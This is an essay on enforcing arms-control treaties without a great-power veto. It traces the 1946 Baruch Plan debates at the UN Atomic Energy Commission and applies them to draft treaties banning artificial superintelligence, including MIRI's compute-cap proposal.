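# Enforcement without a great-power veto, from the Baruch Plan of 1946 to AI treaty drafts

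## The veto, the 1946 talks and the AI treaty drafts

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented it to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. He insisted that states that broke the rules face certain punishment, and that no great power be able to veto it. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and by early 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan had failed. Eighty years later, people drafting treaties to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, face the same difficulty, because the states closest to building it, the United States and China, can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

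A treaty that other states can enforce only with the violator's consent does not restrain the violator, but a great power has a strong reason not to sign a treaty that can be enforced without its consent. The first claim is close to plain logic, though a state caught cheating may still lose trade or provoke a rival into doing the same, and neither consequence requires a vote. The second is only a prediction about governments, and it could be wrong where a power fears its rival's programme more than it values the freedom to pursue its own.

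### The Charter rules

The United Nations Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, and under Article 25 every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can only make recommendations on these matters. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms, and the other five are permanent: China, France, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States.

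The permanent members' veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. Security Council decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A proposal supported by fourteen of the fifteen members therefore fails if Russia votes against it, but passes if the only vote against comes from an elected member such as Panama. The current membership and threshold date from 1965. In 1946 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes.

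Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. Under these provisions, the Council can investigate and recommend. Punishment falls under Chapter VII, where no duty to abstain applies. A permanent member accused of breaking a treaty may therefore have to abstain from the vote on a recommended settlement, but it can still vote on its own punishment.

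Under Article 39 of Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. A treaty violation is not on that list, so someone would have to persuade the Council that it amounts to a threat to the peace. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures in the meantime. Article 41 covers sanctions short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers those sanctions inadequate. A permanent member can stop the process at any of these points. In the speech printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch likewise said that the Charter allows penalties only if all five powers concur.

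The obvious ways around a Security Council veto still depend on the Council. If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the state that won the case may turn to the Council (Article 94). The General Assembly can expel a persistent violator only on the Council's recommendation (Article 6). A regional alliance needs the Council's authorization for enforcement action (Article 53). A new treaty could not simply override Article 2(4)'s ban on the threat or use of force between states, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement.

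Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to use force without the Security Council's prior permission in one case. It preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States that use this right must report to the Council immediately. Building a forbidden weapon or training a forbidden AI model is not obviously an armed attack, so any draft treaty that permits force without a Council vote has to address that condition.

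Any of the five permanent members can block an amendment to remove the veto. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Article 109 sets the same ratification rule for changes that a review conference proposes.

Parties to a separate treaty can still choose their own voting rule for their inspectors and promise in advance to stop selling certain goods to a violator. Authorizing force without the Security Council is much harder, because the UN Charter already regulates the use of force. Much of the variety among the AI drafts comes from how far they extend measures that need no Council vote.

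### The commission of 1946 and the American study behind the plan

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where Baruch spoke, began as a joint proposal by the powers that later quarrelled in it. President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for such a body in Washington on 15 November 1945, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed it together in Moscow on 27 December. According to a United Nations record of January 1946, Britain submitted the resolution on behalf of itself, the Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and Canada. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), on 24 January by 47 votes to none; four of the 51 members did not vote. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand quotes the Soviet delegate welcoming it as the "first important act"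 of the United Nations' joint efforts for peace.

The Commission consisted of every state on the Security Council, plus Canada when it had no Council seat. The UN General Assembly asked it for specific proposals on four matters: the exchange of basic scientific information, control of atomic energy to keep its use peaceful, the elimination of atomic weapons from national arsenals, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" to protect states that complied. The mandate did not explicitly include punishment, though "other means" might cover it. The work was to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. The Commission answered to the Security Council on security matters and could not infringe on the responsibilities of any UN organ. It could recommend a control system without a veto, but it had to send the recommendation to the Security Council, where five states held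 a veto.

The American position grew out of a study that hardly addressed the veto. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, whose March 1946 report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban policed by inspection alone offered no prospect of security. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy shared most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to look for bad faith inside ordinary industry, and one type of uranium plant would need 300 of them. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all the dangerous activities itself. Such work by anyone else would then be a clear danger signal, whatever the explanation.

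Barnard and colleagues wanted the signal to come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to respond. They also wanted the Authority's plants spread across countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain no lead over neighbours with plants of their own. Security would therefore depend on early warning and a balance of plants, and on self-help enforcement, in which states act on their own judgement, at least as much as on any collective decision. The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but they did not work out how a veto would affect that oversight. Atomic Archive's history describes the report's silence on enforcement and the veto as intentional. Baruch's plan kept the Authority and added punishments for violations.

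### AI bans and compute caps

An AI ban treaty would forbid its parties to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) or to let anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. Nobody can directly measure how close a model in training is to ASI, so the treaty would rely mainly on a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

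The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely catastrophe, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training above 10²² FLOP would require monitoring and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, would be capped at 10²³. By 2025 about thirty models, beginning with GPT-4, had used more than 10²⁵, over ten times the 10²⁴ limit. The draft would also move any cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. At their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

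MIRI draws on atomic precedents partly because nuclear agreements are the best-known case of rival states jointly holding back a dangerous technology. Its draft's opening prohibition follows Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the rules on consolidating chips draw on START I, the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1991. Barnard and colleagues thought atomic control was feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. According to MIRI, advanced chips also play a similar role in AI, because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses.

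MIRI concedes that the comparison with arms control is imperfect. Software is harder to monitor than warheads, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, so the draft also restricts research. The precedents are strongest on counting and inspection, and their weakness on enforcement matters more for this report's question. As a precedent for lawful military action against a violator, MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which has never been available against a permanent member that votes no.

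No government had adopted a treaty of this kind by December 2026. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which commits them to meetings but not to limits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the article's term for AI). The American treasury secretary disclosed the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks included it. Trump also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, published on 24 November 2026, reports an appeal rather than an agreement.

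*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a United States bill from Sanders and Casar, would instead impose a national ban, with up to twenty years in prison for individuals who break it. It would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against ASI. Congress has not passed the bill. Senator Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

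Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, show that states can have a veto outside the Security Council. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but on 21 November 2026 the meeting agreed only to two more years of talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Leaving the Security Council out of an AI treaty would therefore achieve little if the treaty's own council decided by consensus.

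### The four enforcement decisions

A demand for "no veto" is incomplete unless it specifies which decision it applies to. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and satellite images suggest that a permanent member is running a large undeclared data centre. Four enforcement decisions would follow.

- **To inspect.** Without a veto, inspectors can set out even though the suspect objects. The suspect can still lock the gate, so the rule is worth little unless the treaty also treats refusal as a violation. In the Security Council an investigation falls under Chapter VI, where a party to a dispute must abstain, but its friends need not.
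- **To find that a violation occurred.** Here "no veto" means that a majority, or a technical body, can rule that the training run broke the cap. Such a ruling moves no troops and stops no trade. It does take away the suspect's claim that nothing has been proved, and other states may need it before they act on their own.
- **To order a sanction.** Now the decision places duties on others, for instance to stop selling chips to the violator. Removing the veto here binds the states that must bear the cost as well as the state that broke the rules, so a government with no plan to cheat may still object.
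- **To carry the sanction out.** Voting rules matter least at this point. Under Article 43 of the Charter even the Council obtains armed forces only through agreements that each contributing state has ratified. A government that voted for an embargo can neglect to police its exporters. A treaty can authorize willing states to act, but it cannot supply the will, and against a nuclear power the will may be missing.

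A draft treaty can drop the veto at one stage of enforcement and keep it at another. If inspections were free of the veto but sanctions could be blocked, inspectors could at least warn the other parties of a violation, which is roughly the security Barnard and colleagues had in mind. A treaty with automatic sanctions but a veto over inspections would punish only violators that allowed themselves to be inspected. MIRI's November 2025 draft covers inspection, disputes and force in separate articles, so each has to be checked separately for a veto.

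### Shielding oneself and shielding an ally

A permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or another state, and the two uses need different remedies. Stopping the accused state from voting is enough to prevent the first use. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter already does this for decisions under Chapter VI, and a treaty could extend the rule to findings and sanctions. The rule follows the respectable principle that nobody should judge their own case, and it leaves every power its vote in all other cases.

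Removing the veto only from the accused state would not stop a permanent member from protecting an ally. If a small country hosts a forbidden training run in data centres owned by a permanent member's companies, the small country is the accused, and it has no veto to lose. The permanent member is not formally a party to the case, so it can still use its veto. Closing this gap would require taking the veto from every member in every enforcement case. That asks far more of the great powers, because they would give up the ability to protect their allies as well as themselves. Such a case would also invite disputes over who the accused really is, since the permanent member's companies own the machines.

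## Baruch's demand for certain punishment with no veto

Baruch wanted to stop great powers from using the veto for themselves or for an ally. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission on 14 June 1946. He was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", meaning atomic energy, so the Security Council would have kept its voting rules for everything else.

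In the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, Baruch also argued that a country giving up "winning weapons" needs a guarantee against biological and gas weapons, and perhaps against war itself. He left this wider guarantee out of his formal conditions. If the United States had insisted on it, the exception to the veto could hardly have been limited to atomic energy, because the Security Council's enforcement measures against ordinary aggression also require the consent of its five permanent members.

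### Five offences

Baruch proposed that the treaty fix penalties in advance for five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating atomic material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owns or licenses;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
5. creating or running a dangerous project without the Authority's licence, or in breach of it.

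Baruch left governments room to bargain over how severe the penalties should be, but much less over their speed and certainty. He wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". He also called for "condign punishments", meaning punishments that fit the offence, but he offered no scale, so it was unclear whether a state that hid a few kilograms of plutonium would be punished less than one that built a bomb.

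Some of these offences are much easier to prove than others. Everyone would know if a state had used a bomb. The seizure of a plant would be almost as obvious, since the Authority's own staff would be working in the building. Interference is an offence only if it is wilful, so someone would have to decide why a local official had turned the inspectors away. The licensing offence depends on which projects count as dangerous, and Baruch conceded that this line was not "hard and fast" and would need revision as the science changed. Under the American proposals of early July, the Authority would redraw it from time to time. A state that gave up its veto over penalties for unlicensed projects would therefore accept certain punishment under a rule that others could later rewrite, which is a far bigger concession than accepting punishment for using a bomb.

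Whether the ban on vetoes covered all five offences is unclear. Baruch applied it to states that broke their agreements not to develop or use atomic energy "for destructive purposes". A government that ran an unlicensed reactor to generate electricity would commit the fifth offence without obviously having a destructive purpose. Baruch probably meant the whole list, since he turned to the veto immediately after reading it out, but the treaty's drafters would have had to specify which offences the ban covered.

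Of the four enforcement decisions, Baruch explicitly applied "no veto" only to ordering sanctions. He dealt with inspection separately, demanding that the treaty give the Authority's staff a right of adequate access to every country. He did not specify who would rule that a violation had occurred.

Baruch also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, where American, British, French and Soviet judges were then trying the surviving German leaders. Punishing individuals affects the people who gave the orders and spares the population that an embargo or a war would hurt. But the Allies held the Nuremberg defendants because Germany had lost the war and surrendered, and the trial provided no method for arresting the leaders of an undefeated great power. The idea might have worked against a plant manager whose own government was willing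 to hand him over.

### The twelve-month argument

Baruch's case for settling punishment beforehand runs roughly as follows:

1. A country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb.
2. Once the Authority has built plants in several countries, a government that seizes one could make a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it has prepared in secret.
3. A long debate over how to respond would use up that time.
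4. Under the Charter, any of the five great powers can block a penalty altogether.
5. The treaty must therefore fix the penalties in advance, and nobody may veto them.

The shortage of time and the power to block punishment call for different remedies. If time is short, governments should agree on the penalties beforehand, whoever the violator turns out to be. The veto is a separate problem, because a delegate can cast one in a minute, and it would protect a violator just as well if the bomb were ten years away. A treaty could fix its penalties in advance and still let a great power block them, or abolish the veto and leave the penalties to be debated case by case. The demand for no veto also doesn't depend on the lines about delay. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (Evatt, 1946), an abridged text of the speech that Australia's foreign minister cabled home the same day, kept the 12-month estimate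 and the veto passage but omitted Baruch's warning that the bomb "does not wait upon debate".

Twelve months is also a long time for a debate, since the Security Council can meet within days. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, which would give the other powers even longer. The estimate is more convincing as a limit on the time available to prepare a response, because governments may well need most of a year to assemble an army or organize an effective embargo. Secret preparation would shorten the period by an unknown amount, and Baruch admitted that nobody could do more than estimate it.

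The plan created much of this danger. A country without atomic plants would have needed several years to build a bomb, and Baruch's estimate fell to 12 months only because the Authority would have built plants on national territory. He accepted that risk to gain the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to avoid having all the plants in one region.

Even with penalties fixed in advance, governments could still argue about whether a violation had occurred. Suppose a government sends troops into a plant and says they are protecting it from saboteurs. The treaty may prescribe the punishment for seizing a plant, but someone still has to rule on whether this was a seizure. If the treaty doesn't name a judge, the violator's friends could oppose a finding of seizure instead of opposing the punishment.

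### Penalties before disarmament

Baruch also wanted the punishments in place before the United States gave up its bombs. The country would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its full knowledge of production only after the nations had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. Even then, the offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could still reject the treaty.

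*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that earlier American commitments had required safeguards at each stage of the transition. Baruch in effect added penalties to the safeguards that had to come first. There is a reasonable case for that order, because a country that disarms before the penalties exist has no remedy if another country cheats. Evatt, who chaired the sub-committee that took up the proposals, told the Soviet delegate in early July that without some assurance of control and inspection, nobody could know whether governments were keeping their promises to renounce the bomb.

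The order looked different to a state without bombs, which would give up the veto's protection while the United States still had an arsenal and was adding to it. During that period, only the United States could carry out an atomic punishment, and the treaty would not yet forbid it to possess the weapons. The end of the period was also uncertain, because Baruch had promised to dispose of the bombs only "pursuant to the terms of the treaty". According to a record in U.S. State Department files, Admiral Turner pointed out at a meeting in August that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them. He thought it might be dangerous for the public to believe otherwise.

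### Early warning and a balance of plants

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had relied on early warning and on spreading nuclear plants among countries, instead of on punishment. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its neighbours could use their own to arm during the months it would need to build weapons. This response required no vote, so no country could veto it.

The scheme did more to protect against surprise than to make states obey. If one government seized its plants and its neighbours then took theirs, international control would end and several countries would be building bombs. Countries without plants would have to rely on friends, or on the United States. The consultants imagined only a modest role for the Security Council. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared its possible oversight of the Authority with the work of congressional appropriations and investigating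 committees, which question officials and examine budgets but have no power to punish states.

Baruch kept most of this arrangement, including the spread of plants around the world. He was more doubtful about denaturing, which means treating atomic fuel so that it is hard to use in a bomb, and thought the public had overestimated it as a safety measure. If denaturing is less effective, other states have less warning before a violator can build a bomb, and a treaty depends more on how they respond in that time.

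John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's delegation, heard Robert Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, explain the report at Baruch's home on 5 April. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Oppenheimer had great faith in the American people to act quickly if a foreign nation broke the rules. Hancock was doubtful and pointed to the 1930s. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, yet the other powers had not prepared, and he doubted that official confirmation would have taken them to war. He thought that launching an atomic attack over a violation would put a heavy strain on "the moral fibre of America", and he called this "the crux of the issue".

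This is a serious objection to relying on warning alone, but it also counts against Baruch's remedy. If governments would not fight over rearmament they knew about, a promise to punish it might not make them act either. Germany's rearmament had already broken the Treaty of Versailles, and nobody stopped it. At best, a prior commitment makes it politically harder to do nothing and gives leaders who want to act a legal duty to cite.

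According to the same note, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one, and he favoured making an honourable offer to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. He and Hancock differed mainly over what would happen if a country accepted the offer and then cheated.

### How the demand became American policy

President Truman appointed Baruch on 18 March, shortly before the State Department released the consultants' report. Baruch resented its publication because he feared it would make him a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He took up his duties only after Truman and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, convinced him that his own views would count. He asked the consultants and Acheson's committee to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly to remain free to disagree with him in public. As a result, the delegation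 that added penalties to the warning scheme did not include the people who had designed it.

The final decisions came in the weeks before the speech. The U.S. State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* includes a memorandum from Acheson to Byrnes, one from Baruch to Truman, and one that Truman sent to Baruch on 7 June, a week before Baruch spoke. Admirals Leahy and Nimitz and General Eisenhower also wrote to Baruch.

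Truman publicly backed the plan at a news conference on 20 June, saying that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President" (Truman Library, 1946). A reporter then asked whether he endorsed the provisions "that the veto power be retained until some time", a muddled question, since Baruch had asked for the veto to be removed. Truman answered that he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it". He clearly supported the plan as a whole, but we can infer little from this answer about how he understood the veto clause. Asked whether the American position was open to negotiation, he said that "of course" there would be negotiation and that it might produce an agreement. So less than a week after Baruch's speech, Truman was not treating its terms as final, at least in public.

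Others had doubts about the clause or its timing. TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported warm approval in the hall and a favourable response from most of the American press, but many delegates complained in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Inside the State Department, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (Doyle, 1946) advised Acheson in late June to confine the talks to what an international authority would do. Doyle thought it unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now". He was objecting to the order of business and may not have opposed punishment itself. Other governments might have found penalties easier to discuss once they knew what the Authority was allowed to do to them. But Baruch's order also made sense, because a government that agreed to everything else and then rejected enforcement would have wasted months of work on a treaty the United States would not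 sign.

### Who would punish a great power, and with what

Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishment. The Security Council was the obvious candidate, but it would have needed either an amendment to the Charter or a binding promise from all five permanent members not to use their vetoes in atomic cases. It would also have needed troops from member states.

The Authority was another possible enforcer. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) summarizes a memorandum on the Authority's functions that the American delegation submitted at the start of July. The treaty would define violations, their consequences, and the procedures for detecting, establishing and punishing them, including "administrative action by the authority". The Americans also proposed to share the benefits of atomic research with the peoples of the member states for as long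 as each state observed its obligations. Under that condition, the Authority could punish a violator quickly and without an army by cutting off its supply of isotopes, reactor fuel or power. This would hurt a small country that depended on those supplies, but it would do much less to a government that had just seized a plant and the material inside.

A stronger Authority might have had bombs of its own. The Americans wanted it to have the sole right to research atomic explosives. A second cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, sent on 5 July, reported that they had left open for the time being whether it could also make and stockpile atomic weapons. An armed Authority could in principle have punished any state without borrowing a national army. But its members would have had to decide who could order an atomic attack, and a veto over that order would again have let a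 single member block punishment. A host government might also have seized the stockpile.

That leaves national armed forces, which in practice meant American ones. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, and about 1.4 million remained in the Army at the end of June, so invading the Soviet Union to close an illegal plant was hardly a serious option. The alternative was bombing, which Hancock had already doubted Americans would accept. Baruch described no way to punish a great power by force without starting a major war, and removing the veto would not have created one.

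Baruch's defenders can answer that a certain punishment may never have to be carried out, because the threat deters the crime, as in most criminal law. But deterrence works only if the violator believes the threat, and a treaty can guarantee that punishment is ordered without making anyone willing to carry it out. The clause would probably have restrained weaker states well before it restrained the Soviet Union or the United States.

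### Self-defence as the other meaning of "no veto"

In July 1946 the Commission's sub-committee considered a route that needed no vote in the Security Council. Evatt had argued on 5 July that the Council's powers under the Charter were designed to stop aggression with any weapon and were not wide enough to manage an atomic industry. A subsidiary of the Council would have no more power than the Council itself, he reasoned, so the Authority needed its own treaty. In his fuller analysis, reported in another July cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, the Authority would be autonomous and could bring serious breaches to the Council's notice. Evatt added that some violations might be grave enough to allow self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

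The other delegations were not ready to take a position, though the Americans shared his hope for a workable agency. The American delegation submitted its own memorandum on the Authority's relations with the United Nations on 12 July. By the end of the year the Commission had included the self-defence argument in its recommendations, which drew largely on American proposals. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the treaty would bar any veto that protected a wilful violator. If a state committed a serious violation, the Authority would notify the Security Council, the General Assembly and the other parties to the treaty. The gravest violations might entitle states to act in self-defence.

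In Baruch's speech, "no veto" suggests a collective decision to punish that no single power can stop. Self-defence under Article 51 avoids the veto in a different way, because states may act before the Council has made any decision that could be blocked. A permanent member that is bombing a violator's plant can even veto the Council measures that would end its right to use force. The American delegation could therefore have dropped its demand to change the Council's voting rules and still kept a legal argument for acting against a violator.

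Most of Baruch's offences would not count as an armed attack under Article 51. Using a bomb would, but secretly separating plutonium is not an attack in any ordinary sense, and a government that sends troops into a plant on its own soil has not invaded another country. The treaty's members could have agreed to treat such acts as the beginning of an attack. But a treaty cannot override the Charter, so they would have had to show that they were interpreting it. The Protective Actions in MIRI's AI drafts, which a party may take without a council vote, face a similar difficulty.

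Relying on self-defence would also have made punishment less certain than Baruch wanted. Article 51 permits states to use force but does not require it, so each government would judge for itself whether a violation was grave enough and whether to risk responding. A weak country could not defend itself against a strong one without help. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet government came out against any weakening of the veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, so the Soviets also had good reason to expect that the United States would do the judging.

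## The dispute over the veto in the Atomic Energy Commission

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a plan to ban atomic weapons first, set out in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). *The Security Council*, a United Nations yearbook chapter, summarizes the proposal. States would stop producing and using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each government would punish violations severely under its own laws. The treaty would bind all states, including those outside the United Nations. But it would take effect only once the Security Council had approved it and the five permanent members had ratified it, so any of the five could have blocked it.

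Gromyko held to the principle of sovereignty, under which nations would punish violators within their own borders. National courts could deal with a smuggler or a rogue scientist, but they would be little use against a government that had itself ordered the bomb, because that government would also employ the prosecutors. The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, doubted that a ban alone would hold. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of July 1946, he listed failed conventions against particular weapons and methods of war, including a ban on poisoning wells.

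Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places this at a closed meeting of the Security Council. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) lists a meeting of the Commission's control committee on the same day, which seems a likelier setting. A week later Gromyko told that committee that his critics had misread the Soviet plan. He said the plan assumed that the Security Council would act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. This answered the complaint about national courts but left the veto in place.

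### The case for unanimity

Gromyko defended the veto at length in the Security Council on 14 February 1947, in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said that nobody objected to punishing violators, and that the dispute was over whether the Council would order the punishment in accordance with the Charter or in breach of it. Article 27 required the five permanent members to agree on sanctions, and he considered this unanimity a foundation of the United Nations' existence.

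The Soviet Union had joined an organization whose Council could issue binding orders, and the veto ensured that the Council could never issue one against it. Less than a year after the Charter came into force, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up that protection in the field where it was weakest. A government can reasonably refuse to renegotiate on those terms, even if it does not intend to break the new treaty.

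The request was harder for the Soviet Union to accept because a voting rule that applied equally to everyone would have left it much more likely to be punished than the United States. According to nuremberg.media, the objection was that majority voting would decide matters and the United States had the majority. In early 1947 the Security Council had eleven members, and only Poland was aligned with the Soviet Union. If any seven votes had been enough to order a sanction, the United States could have lost two of the other eight members and still won. To block a sanction, the Soviet Union and Poland would have needed three of those eight to withhold their votes. To punish the United States, they would have needed five of the eight to join them, and the eight included Britain, France and Australia.

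The Atomic Energy Commission decided by simple majority, and the important votes in November and December 1946 and March 1947 each ended with ten in favour and two abstentions. But these votes concerned drafting and procedure. Egypt and Brazil risked little by supporting a report, and either might have hesitated before voting for sanctions that could lead to war with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could not be sure they would hesitate, and under the American plan it would have had no other protection against sanctions.

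France, a Western power, also offered an argument for unanimity. In 1947 French officers were helping to draw up principles for the armed forces that members would lend to the Security Council. According to the United Nations yearbook, they accepted that the five permanent members would have to agree before the Council used these forces. They thought the system would be limited but would still confine conflicts to their place of origin. If a majority could order force against a great power, a dispute over one atomic plant could become a world war begun by the United Nations. The veto prevents that, but it leaves the great power unpunished.

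Gromyko was much less convincing on how the Security Council could punish a permanent member that voted no. He said that only "naïve people" could believe that unanimity might obstruct action against violators, but he did not explain why they were wrong. He also complained that the American plan treated the great powers as the most likely violators and sowed suspicion among them. But they were, since few other countries had the industry to build a bomb. Gromyko made clear why the Soviet Union would refuse majority rule, but he did not show that a treaty with the veto could restrain the Soviet Union or the United States.

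### What Molotov conceded

For most of the autumn the Commission avoided the question of the veto. Evatt had reported on 12 July that the delegations would have to settle how the control system related to the United Nations before they could agree on a plan. A legal committee was supposed to study this, but in August the Commission's working committee told it to wait for further instructions. Scientists then spent eight weeks on whether control was technically possible, and in October the delegations accepted a Canadian proposal to consider safeguards one stage of production at a time. They reached agreement about mines, refineries and reactors, but apparently went into the December vote without legal advice on whether a treaty could set the veto aside.

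The Soviet position changed in the General Assembly instead. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov was proposing general disarmament there, and he suggested to Stalin in a cable of 7 November that they add an international control body, created through the Security Council. The cable is in the University of Maryland's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Other delegates feared that a body tied to the Council would be subject to the veto, which would let a suspect state block its own inspection.

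On 4 December, Molotov told the Assembly's political committee that this was a misunderstanding. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Seeking Unanimity* quotes him as saying, "The principle of unanimity has no relevance to the work of control". He added that any attempt to prevent an inspection would violate the Council's decision. Sir Hartley Shawcross, for Britain, called Molotov's statement an important concession. Paul Hasluck, for Australia, thought it opened the way to immediate action.

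The official record shows that the concession was genuine and the Soviet government stood by it. On 14 February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the control body could carry out inspections under its own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases", and he cited Molotov's statement as the Soviet position. In June 1947, according to the United Nations yearbook, the Soviet delegate said that the veto should not apply to the control commission's day-to-day work. The delegate also insisted that punishment for serious violations should always require a Security Council decision.

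Molotov's concession still left the veto in place for the decisions that would create the control body and set its rules, so a permanent member could have refused to agree until the rules kept inspectors away from whatever it wanted to hide. The phrase "in appropriate cases" also left unclear which of the body's decisions a majority could take. Blocking an inspection would have been a violation, but only the Security Council could have punished it, and a permanent member that blocked one could have vetoed the punishment.

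The table compares the Commission's report of December 1946 with the Soviet position that emerged between Molotov's speech and June 1947.

| Decision | Commission's report | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| To inspect | No government may obstruct it, by veto or otherwise | No veto over daily work, but a veto over the founding rules |
| To find that a violation occurred | The treaty will set the method | The control body investigates and reports to the Security Council; who makes the final finding is unclear |
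| To order a sanction | No veto may protect a wilful violator | The Security Council decides, with the veto |
| To carry the sanction out | The treaty will provide for enforcement, free of the veto | The Security Council acts under the Charter, with the veto |

Setting aside the founding rules, the two sides were close on inspection, far apart on sanctions, and somewhere in between on the finding of a violation. Under the Soviet proposals of June 1947, the control commission could investigate suspected violations and recommend measures to the Security Council. If the commission had been able to adopt such a recommendation by majority vote, other governments would have had an official accusation even when the Council did nothing. This would have resembled the early-warning scheme of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but without the international ownership of plants that was meant to make the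 warning reliable.

### The December vote

Baruch did not treat Molotov's statement as a settlement, and the next day he asked the Commission to adopt the American principles, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, for its report to the Security Council. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described this as the start of a "showdown drive".

Other delegations looked for softer wording. Under Canada's amendment of 20 December, the Commission would adopt the American principles without binding itself to the American text. The drafters could then bring the report into line with a disarmament resolution that the Assembly had just passed unanimously. Poland abstained on the amended resolution and the Soviet delegate took no part. Kihss reported that some delegations also sought the same result without using the word "veto". That might have spared Soviet pride,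 but Gromyko said on 30 December that he objected to the substance of the clause as well as its wording.

Mexico proposed a paragraph on the part of the problem where members were closest to agreement. Under its amendment, the great powers' unanimity rule would not apply to the authority's work, and no government could use a veto to obstruct control or inspection. Molotov had said nearly the same thing three weeks earlier. Even so, when the working committee sent the draft to the full Commission, it listed the Mexican paragraph in its covering letter among the points on which members had not agreed, possibly because the amendment also barred any veto over the authority's duties under the treaty. If those duties included punishing states, the paragraph would have gone well beyond inspection.

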